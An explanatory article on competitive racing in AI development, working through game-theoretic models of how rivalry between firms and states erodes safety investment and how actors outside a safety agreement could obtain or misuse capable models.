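# Racing in AI development, and the risk from actors outside any safety agreement

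## The two claims and the terms they use

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Two worries about the race recur in debates on AI policy. The racing claim is that competition leads developers to spend less on safety. The outsider claim is that a small, poorly funded or hidden actor could build or misuse a capable system even if the leading developers and governments agreed on limits.

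People who make the outsider claim often speak of "unaligned actors", a misleading phrase because it refers to people, groups or states, not AI systems. An unaligned actor is outside a safety agreement or hostile to its aims. A *misaligned model* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate the two by cause. In misuse, the harm comes from what a person wants and the system may work exactly as designed, while in misalignment the system causes harm despite good intentions. For example, someone who gets a perfectly obedient model to write malware is an unaligned actor, but the model is not misaligned.

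Developers have made the racing claim about themselves. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as able as people at all cognitive work) could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI's announcement *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) warned that competitive pressure could cause AI companies to under-invest in safety. The paper behind it, by three researchers then at OpenAI, is still the clearest account of how this would happen.

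### Why a rival changes the choice

Safety investment is the time, staff, computing power and forgone revenue that a developer devotes to making a system safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes testing during development, studying a system's social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or drop a project that fails. Most of this takes time as well as money. *To regulate or not* (2019) represents the trade-off with two parameters. Safe developers bear a cost *c* that the others skip, and they move at speed 1 while the others move at a speed *s* greater than 1.

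Moving slowly is a greater disadvantage when being first brings larger gains. An early firm can sign up users who will find it hard to switch, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. So when one firm cuts its safety work to go faster, its rival's expected position in the race worsens, which gives the rival a reason to cut too. This is a race to the bottom, in which each rival lowers a standard to avoid losing ground, and all end up with a lower standard than they would have chosen together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the idea into a mathematical model in 2013, but a much simpler example shows the logic.

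Suppose firms A and B are building the same kind of system, and each can either test it fully or hurry. Arriving first is worth 8 and arriving second is worth 2. A firm that hurries always beats one that tests fully. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to arrive first, so each expects 5. A fully tested system is safe, but a hurried system that arrives first may cause an accident in which each firm loses 20, whichever of them built it. The numbers are invented and only their order matters. A's expected result comes first in each pair.

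| Choices | Accident chance 10% | Accident chance 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A hurries, B tests fully | 6, 0 | 4, −2 |
| A tests fully, B hurries | 0, 6 | −2, 4 |
| Both hurry | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

In the 10% column, if B tests fully, A gets 6 by hurrying and 5 by testing. If B hurries, A gets 3 by hurrying and 0 by testing. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and so does B, so they get 3 each when they could have had 5 each if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both to hurry, meaning that this is the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

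At a 20% risk of an accident, the prize is the same, but hurrying past a careful rival now brings 4, less than the 5 from testing alongside it. "Both test fully" is therefore now a Nash equilibrium. "Both hurry" remains one too, because a firm that tests alone gets −2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained but hurries if it expects the other to hurry. The switch comes at 15%, where the expected accident loss (15% of 20, or 3) equals the gain from overtaking. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. In their model, firms also find it harder to maintain a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

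The 10% column also contains an externality, a loss that an actor's choice imposes on others and that the actor does not count. When A skips testing to get ahead of a careful rival, it exposes both firms to an expected accident loss of 2 each. A goes ahead because it counts only its own 2, which is less than the 3 it gains in prize money. If a court made A pay B's 2 as well, A's expected loss would be 4, and it would test. The table also leaves out losses to people outside both firms. Askell and colleagues give the example of a possible brake fault that led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018 and endangered pedestrians as well as buyers. Courts can correct some of this, but they can't collect more than a company owns, so a company may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

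In the 20% column, A must be more than 75% sure that B will hold back before restraint is A's better choice. If the accident chance were 50%, being 30% sure would be enough. Katzke and Futerman rely on this drop in the required confidence in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) to argue that states could keep an agreement not to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) even with quite imperfect means of checking on each other, because the danger is so great. The argument holds only if both sides see the danger. If B's managers believe the accident chance is 5%, B will hurry whatever the true figure is.

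Writers disagree about which column describes the real race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma to advocates of racing, but argues that winning is worth less than they assume because the winner may not come to dominate the losers. With a smaller prize, racing is no longer always the best response to what the other side does. A LessWrong post of August 2026, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates how high the risk must be for building alone to be worse than nobody building. Let winning be worth *W*, disaster be worth −*D*, and nobody building be worth 0, and let *q* be the chance of disaster. Building alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore prefer a mutual halt at any risk above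 10%. If they think disaster is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

The algebra is correct, but much depends on the ratio. A reader commented on the post that fast AI progress might decide whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever, which would make *W* very large for the people in charge. It is also possible for both racers to prefer racing. In Domingos and Han's experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the stage payoffs give each player 2 per round if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe, which is called a Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only when the accumulated risk of losing everything is counted.

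Competition need not lower safety. Askell and colleagues concede that being first is sometimes worth little, since a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom. They answer that regulators, courts and buyers have made selling a dangerous drug expensive. In 2019 they thought those pressures were weaker in AI, partly because customers have few ways to judge whether a complex model is safe.

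### Where a cut in safety would show

A payoff table can show that cutting safety would be rational under certain assumptions, but not that any developer did it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that the effects of competition on evaluation, access and deployment timing need to be established in each setting. Supporting the racing claim therefore requires finding a developer that did less for safety than it would have done without its rival. There are four places to look for this evidence.

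- Testing time: how long evaluators have with a finished model before release, and whether they complete the tests they planned. Grey and Segerie expect developers to cut planned evaluations short when a competitor announces a breakthrough. The lost weeks may be the ones that matter most, because, as Geist and Lohn argue in a passage that *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes, errors are likeliest just after AI enables a new capability.
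- Staff and computing power. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reporting that the company had also broken its pledge to give the team 20% of its computing power.
- Release decisions: whether a developer holds back a model that fails a safety test, releases it anyway, or rewrites the test.
- Disclosure, meaning whether it publishes test results, failures and incidents. Silence here also makes the other three harder to observe, for customers and for rivals deciding whether to trust it.

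A cut to safety work is weak evidence that competition reduces safety unless something links the cut to a competitor. A company may dissolve a team after an internal quarrel, or shorten testing because its tests have improved. The evidence is stronger when a cut closely follows a rival's launch, when documents show managers giving the rival as their reason, or when cuts are more common in markets with more competition. Evidence against the claim would be developers that keep up long testing while rivals close in, accept a costly delay, or spend more on safety because customers will pay for reliability.

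### Three routes for an outsider

An agreement among the leading developers and governments would be a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once rather than relying on one developer's restraint. It would bind only those who join or whom the members can compel. An actor outside the agreement has three ways to get a capable model, each with quite different obstacles.

An actor outside a safety agreement can train an AI system of its own, which takes chips, electricity and skilled people. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations the computers perform. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would need data centres too large to hide, though they say better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this.

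He can also obtain a model that someone else trained. The easiest way is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A second way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's ability at lower cost. The third is theft, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the companies could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. For downloads, the most important factor is the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in open-weight models. This lag roughly determines how long a restriction at the frontier keeps that capability out of general circulation.

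Someone can also misuse a hosted service, a model that runs on the developer's computers and that customers reach over the internet. To do so, they need an account and a way around the model's refusals. The developer can monitor their use and close the account, which nobody can do to a person running a downloaded model at home.

The risk depends heavily on who the outside actor is. A state-backed team has salaries, spies and perhaps a stock of chips, and could attempt all three routes. A criminal group wants a return on its effort and will mostly use whatever is already available. A lone individual has spare time and a rented server, and how dangerous he is depends largely on how much of a team's work a model can do for him. Grey and Segerie fear that one motivated individual could do what once took a team of experts. Criminal groups and lone individuals are usually low-resource actors, as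 are many smaller states, meaning that they lack the money, chips or staff of a frontier developer or a major state.

The relevant measure for misuse is uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook. If a criminal used a chatbot in an attack but would have managed as well without it, there was no uplift. The outsider claim gains support when people with AI complete harmful tasks that similar people without it can't, or when someone trains a capable model cheaply and without being noticed. It loses support when the two groups do equally well, or when attackers with good models keep failing at steps that software does not help with, such as obtaining materials. Evidence about one route is also weak evidence about the others, since a thief who can run a stolen model may be unable to train its successor.

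### How the claims connect

Racing can itself put powerful AI in the hands of actors outside a safety agreement. Grey and Segerie argue that it makes powerful capabilities more likely to reach bad actors before adequate security is in place. They point to language models able to produce malware and misinformation, which became widely available in 2022 and 2023, before robust countermeasures existed. A developer that trails the leaders may also publish its model's weights to win users it could not otherwise attract, and it can't recall the weights afterwards.

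The influence also runs the other way, since fear of less careful actors is a common reason for refusing to slow down. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American lead, who wrote in 2024 that being "months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objected that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this objection and disputes it. In Time, Katja Grace, a researcher who has argued for years against the arms-race picture, instead compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because Bob might, and he trusts his own footing more than Bob's. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026)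 argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish runner.

In the two-firm example, this fear is a low estimate of the chance that the other side will hold back. The estimate depends partly on one's own conduct, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress, because a state that races persuades its rivals that they must race too. But sometimes the fear has a real basis. The model by Roussel and colleagues includes a region they call Subversion, where the leading state finds it best to pause but the trailing state races on because it sees a small chance to overtake.

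That reasoning applies to an outsider who could plausibly win the race, which today means a major state or another frontier developer. It doesn't apply to a criminal with a downloaded model, who isn't in the race. Faster frontier development doesn't set him back, and after the usual lag it may well give him a better model. The best argument for speed in his case is that defenders may need newer models than attackers have in order to find and repair weaknesses in time. Whether they do depends on facts about cyberattacks and pathogens that a payoff table doesn't contain.

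## A simple model of an AI race, 2013

In the two-firm example, a firm could only test fully or hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose how careful to be on a sliding scale, and calculated how likely the race is to end in disaster. Their report came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, and later modellers still treat it as the foundation of the subject.

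### Capability, safety and enmity

Suppose *n* teams are racing to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. For example, a team with capability 1.4 that takes every precaution scores 0.4. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.9 and a safety level of only 0.3, which scores 0.6.

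The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. In this example, the chance of success is 30% and the chance of disaster is 70%, however careful the loser was.

The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, this rarely changes who wins, but if they range up to 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins. Armstrong and colleagues found that a higher *µ* lowers the risk in every version of the model. They thought *µ* depends mostly on the technology, although funders could favour lines of research in which cutting corners gains little.

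A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A large enough commercial or military prize would have the same effect as hatred between the teams. The paper leaves out values above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to its rival's victory.

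### What the teams know

The paper finds the race's Nash equilibrium under each of three conditions. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected payoff rises by *εse*/*µ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the teams choose that level, or full safety if it is above 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), and it falls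 to zero once *µ* reaches *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, strong teams have less reason to take risks. The equilibrium safety level is *s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, again capped at 1. The most capable team always wins, so disasters happen in races where even the best team is weak. The overall risk is 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) when *µ* is below *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) when it is above.

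If everyone's capability is public, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team must set its own more than *Δ* lower to overtake, for an expected payoff slightly below *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore does better by overtaking only when *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of 0.3. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) if *µ* is greater than *e*.

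With *µ* = 2, these formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each of the five wins only one race in five, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own recklessness. When capabilities are public, adding teams also shrinks the leader's average lead over second place, which is *µ*/(*n* + 1), or 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

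Adding teams can make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. If the same teams could see each other's capabilities, the risk would instead rise from 10% to 22%. Armstrong and colleagues preferred mergers and did not recommend splitting teams up on this basis, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

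Lower enmity between teams reduces any risk there is, because each team has less to lose if a rival wins. The paper suggests lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

The finding about information surprised the authors most. Ignorance is always the safest condition in their model, because a team that learns it is weak is tempted to take risks, and so are two teams that learn they are close. But public information isn't always worse than private, because a leader that can see it is far ahead has no need to cut corners. With two teams and both *µ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise found that revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects, since states that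 discover they are far apart compete less. Secrecy also makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to build, an effect the 2013 model leaves out, as its authors admit in a footnote.

### When the length of the race matters

The race in the 2013 model has a single step, with no benefits along the way. In *To regulate or not*, the race lasts *W* rounds. Developers share a small benefit *b* in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most. One strategy is to start out safe and then repeat the rival's choice from the previous round.

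If the race is short, *B* outweighs everything else. Let *p* be the chance that a developer that always skips precautions suffers a setback and loses its winnings, and let *s* now be its speed relative to a safe developer's. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

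Between 33% and 78%, developers drift into unsafe behaviour even though they would all earn more by being safe, so a rule that enforces safety helps them. Above 78%, they are careful without a rule. Below 33%, they earn more as a group by hurrying, and a rule would reduce their returns. As the number of developers rises above two, the middle range grows until there is no longer a range above it where they are careful without a rule.

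In a long race the final prize is too distant to matter, and developers depend on what they earn each round. In the paper's main example, two developers share a benefit of 4, and safety costs each of them 1. Without inspections, two safe developers therefore earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before allowing for setbacks. Once setbacks are included, the unsafe pair still earns more at any risk below 50%. But at some risks below 50%, developers that copy their rival's last move can keep the whole field safe. In those cases *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging risk-taking, the opposite of its advice for the middle range in a short race.

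This advice depends on whose welfare counts. The paper measures social welfare as the developers' average return, and even when a disaster can spread in the model, it spreads only to other developers in the race. Counting losses to the public would lower the 33% threshold and shrink the range in which regulation does harm. The point about time is more convincing, since a company that expects decades of sales has more to lose from a scandal than one that expects to win everything next year.

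### One prize, one winner, one trade-off

Coming second may still be valuable. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give the first country to build AGI a payoff *A* and the second a smaller payoff *B*. If either country hurries, both payoffs fall by *c*. A careful country beats a hurried one with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Before subtracting *c*, hurrying against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both countries being careful is also an equilibrium.

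With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 2.4. If second place were worth 8, the gain would be only 0.6, and a much smaller shared danger would make mutual care stable. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country might do better than the first by learning from it. They also suggest that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on putting existing models to wide use, in which case the two are not competing for quite the same prize.

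They also allow for income before the race ends. Suppose there is a 90% chance in each round that nobody builds AGI, and take *c* = 1 in the example above, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If each country must choose one approach and stick to it, both being careful is still an equilibrium as long as a careful country earns at least 0.16 more per round than it would by hurrying. That extra income could come from customers who pay more for reliability. If hurrying brings in more sales in the meantime, income instead gives countries another reason to hurry.

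The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster also matters. A losing developer may carry on and build its own system a year later, as Roussel and colleagues note as a limit of their own model. The winner's precautions would not prevent a disaster caused by that second system. In a reply to a reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its author observed that this could strengthen the case for restraint. If a second builder adds a second chance of catastrophe, a country does better to hold back when the risk is high enough, even if its rival is building.

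In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by exactly one unit. That is too simple if haste causes small accidents, because these could turn the public against AI and stall the developer that hurried, as Abraham and colleagues also suggest. Some safety work may therefore prevent at least as much delay as it causes. The rest still slows the developer down, and that part alone is enough to cause the race to the bottom.

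The most important omission from the 2013 model is the option not to build. In the model, someone always wins the race, and a winner who takes enough care is perfectly safe. If no amount of care could make the first system safe in time, developers would have to choose between building it and stopping, and later writers disagree about whether rivals would stop.

### Would a great enough danger stop the race?

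Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger would not stop a race. Two states can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise both states lose *D*. If one state leads by deploying and the follower gets none of the prize, the leader expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The danger term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

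Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, and each state loses 500 in a catastrophe. The state that deploys expects −30 and the one that follows expects −100, so each would rather deploy. But the leader expects a net gain only when the prize is above 137.5. Leading beats following once the prize is above 12.5, and Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 137.5 the suicide region. If each state lost 5,000 in a catastrophe, the upper end would rise to about 1,260 and the lower end would stay the same.

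The result depends on Tan's definition of a follower as a state whose rival has already deployed, so that it suffers the danger whatever it does. Tan openly acknowledges this, treating the rival's acceleration as the default once the race is under way. But if neither state deploys, each gets 0, which is better than −30. The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt, in which a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too.

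*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches the opposite conclusion from nearly the same mathematics. It responds to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but for people who fear AGI, he wrote, building it and firing it are the same act, so deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. The essay replies that 50% is the right threshold only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. In its model, the race becomes a stag hunt when building alone becomes worse than nobody building. That point is also the upper edge of Tan's suicide region, if the cost of deployment is ignored.

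So Tan's argument and the essay's assume the same payoffs but differ on what each side expects the other to do. Tan assumes the rival will deploy, while the essay considers the case where each side can be assured that the other won't. This weakens Tan's claim that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In the example, a pause would hold under the same payoffs if each state could check on the other. Such a pause could still be hard to start, since a state that expects its rival to deploy tomorrow has good reason to deploy today.

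Tan's argument is harder to answer when each side thinks it is the safer one. Suppose a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. By deploying first, it expects to lower the chance of a loss of 500 by five percentage points, which reduces its expected loss by 25. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would rather deploy a commercially worthless system than let its rival go first. Both states can believe this at once, though at most one of them is right. Here, a greater danger makes each side more eager to go first. Tan concludes that a limited disaster could speed up the race, although some people hope it would make developers more cautious.

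Tan would instead change the payoffs, in one of two ways. The first is to have states post collateral, which a state could forfeit if it deployed without safety certification. The collateral would have to be 2*D* to match the loss to both sides, and Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive at least about 48% of it for neither state to deploy too early.

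Roussel and colleagues treat the rival's conduct as a choice, as the essay does. In their model a state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. A safe victory is worth 1, total defeat 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. At full enmity, the 2013 model makes defeat and catastrophe equally bad, so *C* is zero on this scale and a state has no reason to accept defeat to avoid catastrophe.

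When two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, and the model's uncertainty setting is at its low value of 0.1, both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, a state pauses even if its rival races. The second threshold is so high because pausing alone cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, while the state's own chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds would drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

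The thresholds also depend on a generous definition of a pause, in which one of the two states still eventually builds superintelligence and it is certain to be safe. Each state therefore keeps an even chance of winning, which makes a pause easier to accept than a ban on building superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. These show growing concern, but they don't establish how large a value of *C* a head of government would act on.

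A clear lead creates another difficulty, because the laggard can gain by racing while the leader pauses. If one state is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale and both pause, the laggard has about a 12% chance of winning. If only the leader pauses, that chance rises to 38%. With this lead, the Subversion region, where only the leader pauses, covers values of *C* from roughly 1.4 to 3.6. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of risky technology races between states, is more optimistic. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it catches up before using a risky technology.

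Safety research can destabilise a pause by raising the chance that a system is safe. In Tan's example, with a prize of 100, a state does worse by deploying alone than if both states wait, as long as that chance is below 85%. Above 85% it does better by deploying alone, but until the chance reaches about 92%, deployment still lowers the two states' combined payoff. Between those figures the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and trust is no longer enough to sustain the agreement, which would need penalties or a shared prize.

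## Models of 2026 that estimate how much racing adds to risk

Tan's model covers states deciding when to deploy. Companies face a more ordinary choice about how to spend limited chips, money and staff. In 2026 several economists modelled how competition affects this choice, and one of them estimated how much danger competition adds.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on safety slows a firm down but lowers the chance of a catastrophe that hurts every firm. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

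A lottery with invented numbers shows one reason. Suppose an industry spends 12 units on speed, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of that total. With two firms spending 6 units each, a firm that moves one more unit from safety to speed raises its chance from 50% to 54%. With six firms spending 2 units each, the same move raises a firm's chance from 17% to 23%. The smaller firm gains more because its rivals account for more of the total. A firm with no rivals gains nothing from the move because it is already certain to win.

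A year earlier, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In that model, players are most reckless when there are two of them, and further rivals make everyone more careful, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe follows if the loosest choice crosses an unknown threshold. The models probably disagree because a newcomer in the 2025 model brings its own strength rather than taking a share of a fixed pool. If every firm in the lottery has 4 units, one more unit raises a firm's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points when there are two firms, but by only about 3 when there are six. The effect of a new AI company may therefore depend on where its resources come from. A start-up that hires its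 rivals' engineers and buys chips they would have bought is closer to the 2026 model, while a state that builds its own chip industry is closer to the 2025 model.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected losses from doom exceed the value of achieving AGI. Firms still race in these larger markets. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that dropping out would not protect a firm from a rival's catastrophe. Tan's suicide region follows the same logic, and in this model a crowded market is enough to create one.

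Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has room for both kinds of spending. A government that capped computing power would therefore need to know which side the industry was on. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also gives a reason for a public project that puts safety first, since it could lead private firms to be more careful.

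Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A common rule would relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. A wish to keep new competitors out could also explain their behaviour.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the effect of racing among three frontier developers during a dangerous period. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing developers finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule on research that applied to all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 5.8%.

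The numbers are illustrative, not an estimate of the actual danger. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan, the only author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, then checked Claude's output.

In the model, a lab's computing power *K* doubles every six months whatever the labs do. A lab spends a share *x* of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

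d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*).

*φ*(*F*) represents how much AI helps research, and it rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. At full speed, the first half of the climb in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months.

Safety research meanwhile adds to a stock of knowledge *S* at 0.086 units a month. The hazard *λ*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, is

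*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × exp(−*S*).

The *h* term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and the *k* term is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. Adding *λ* over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to *H* of about 1.39.

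Labs that go slower know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. Gan's "value of a month" is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. At racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.11 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.03, so the value of a month is 0.083, or 8.3%. One month of delay would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

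The case for delay depends on how quickly safety knowledge grows. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Gan bases the model's rate of learning on another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that the chance of catastrophe would fall to 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. In the model, labs learn at half the normal rate even if they set aside no computing power for safety.

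### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Each lab has a business that it loses if any lab causes a catastrophe. One lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving early improves a lab's odds, and a lab that arrives a year before two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

A lab that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25% from receiving its money sooner and 2.5% from being more likely to win the prize. If it waits a month alone, the cumulative hazard falls by only a third of the value of a month, because the other two labs carry on. The lab therefore accepts a delay only if the value of a month is at least about 8.3%, three times the 2.75% it gives up. The lower hazard also protects its two rivals' businesses, an externality the lab doesn't count. A shared rule counts all three businesses and ignores the prize, since one of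 the labs will win it at any shared speed. Under that rule, the labs should accept a further month whenever its value is above 0.25%.

Removing the contest or the externality from the model gives the following results.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
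| Externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality accounts for only 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the loss needs three times as strong a reason to slow down. Gan averages the results from the two orders and attributes 65% of the difference to the contest.

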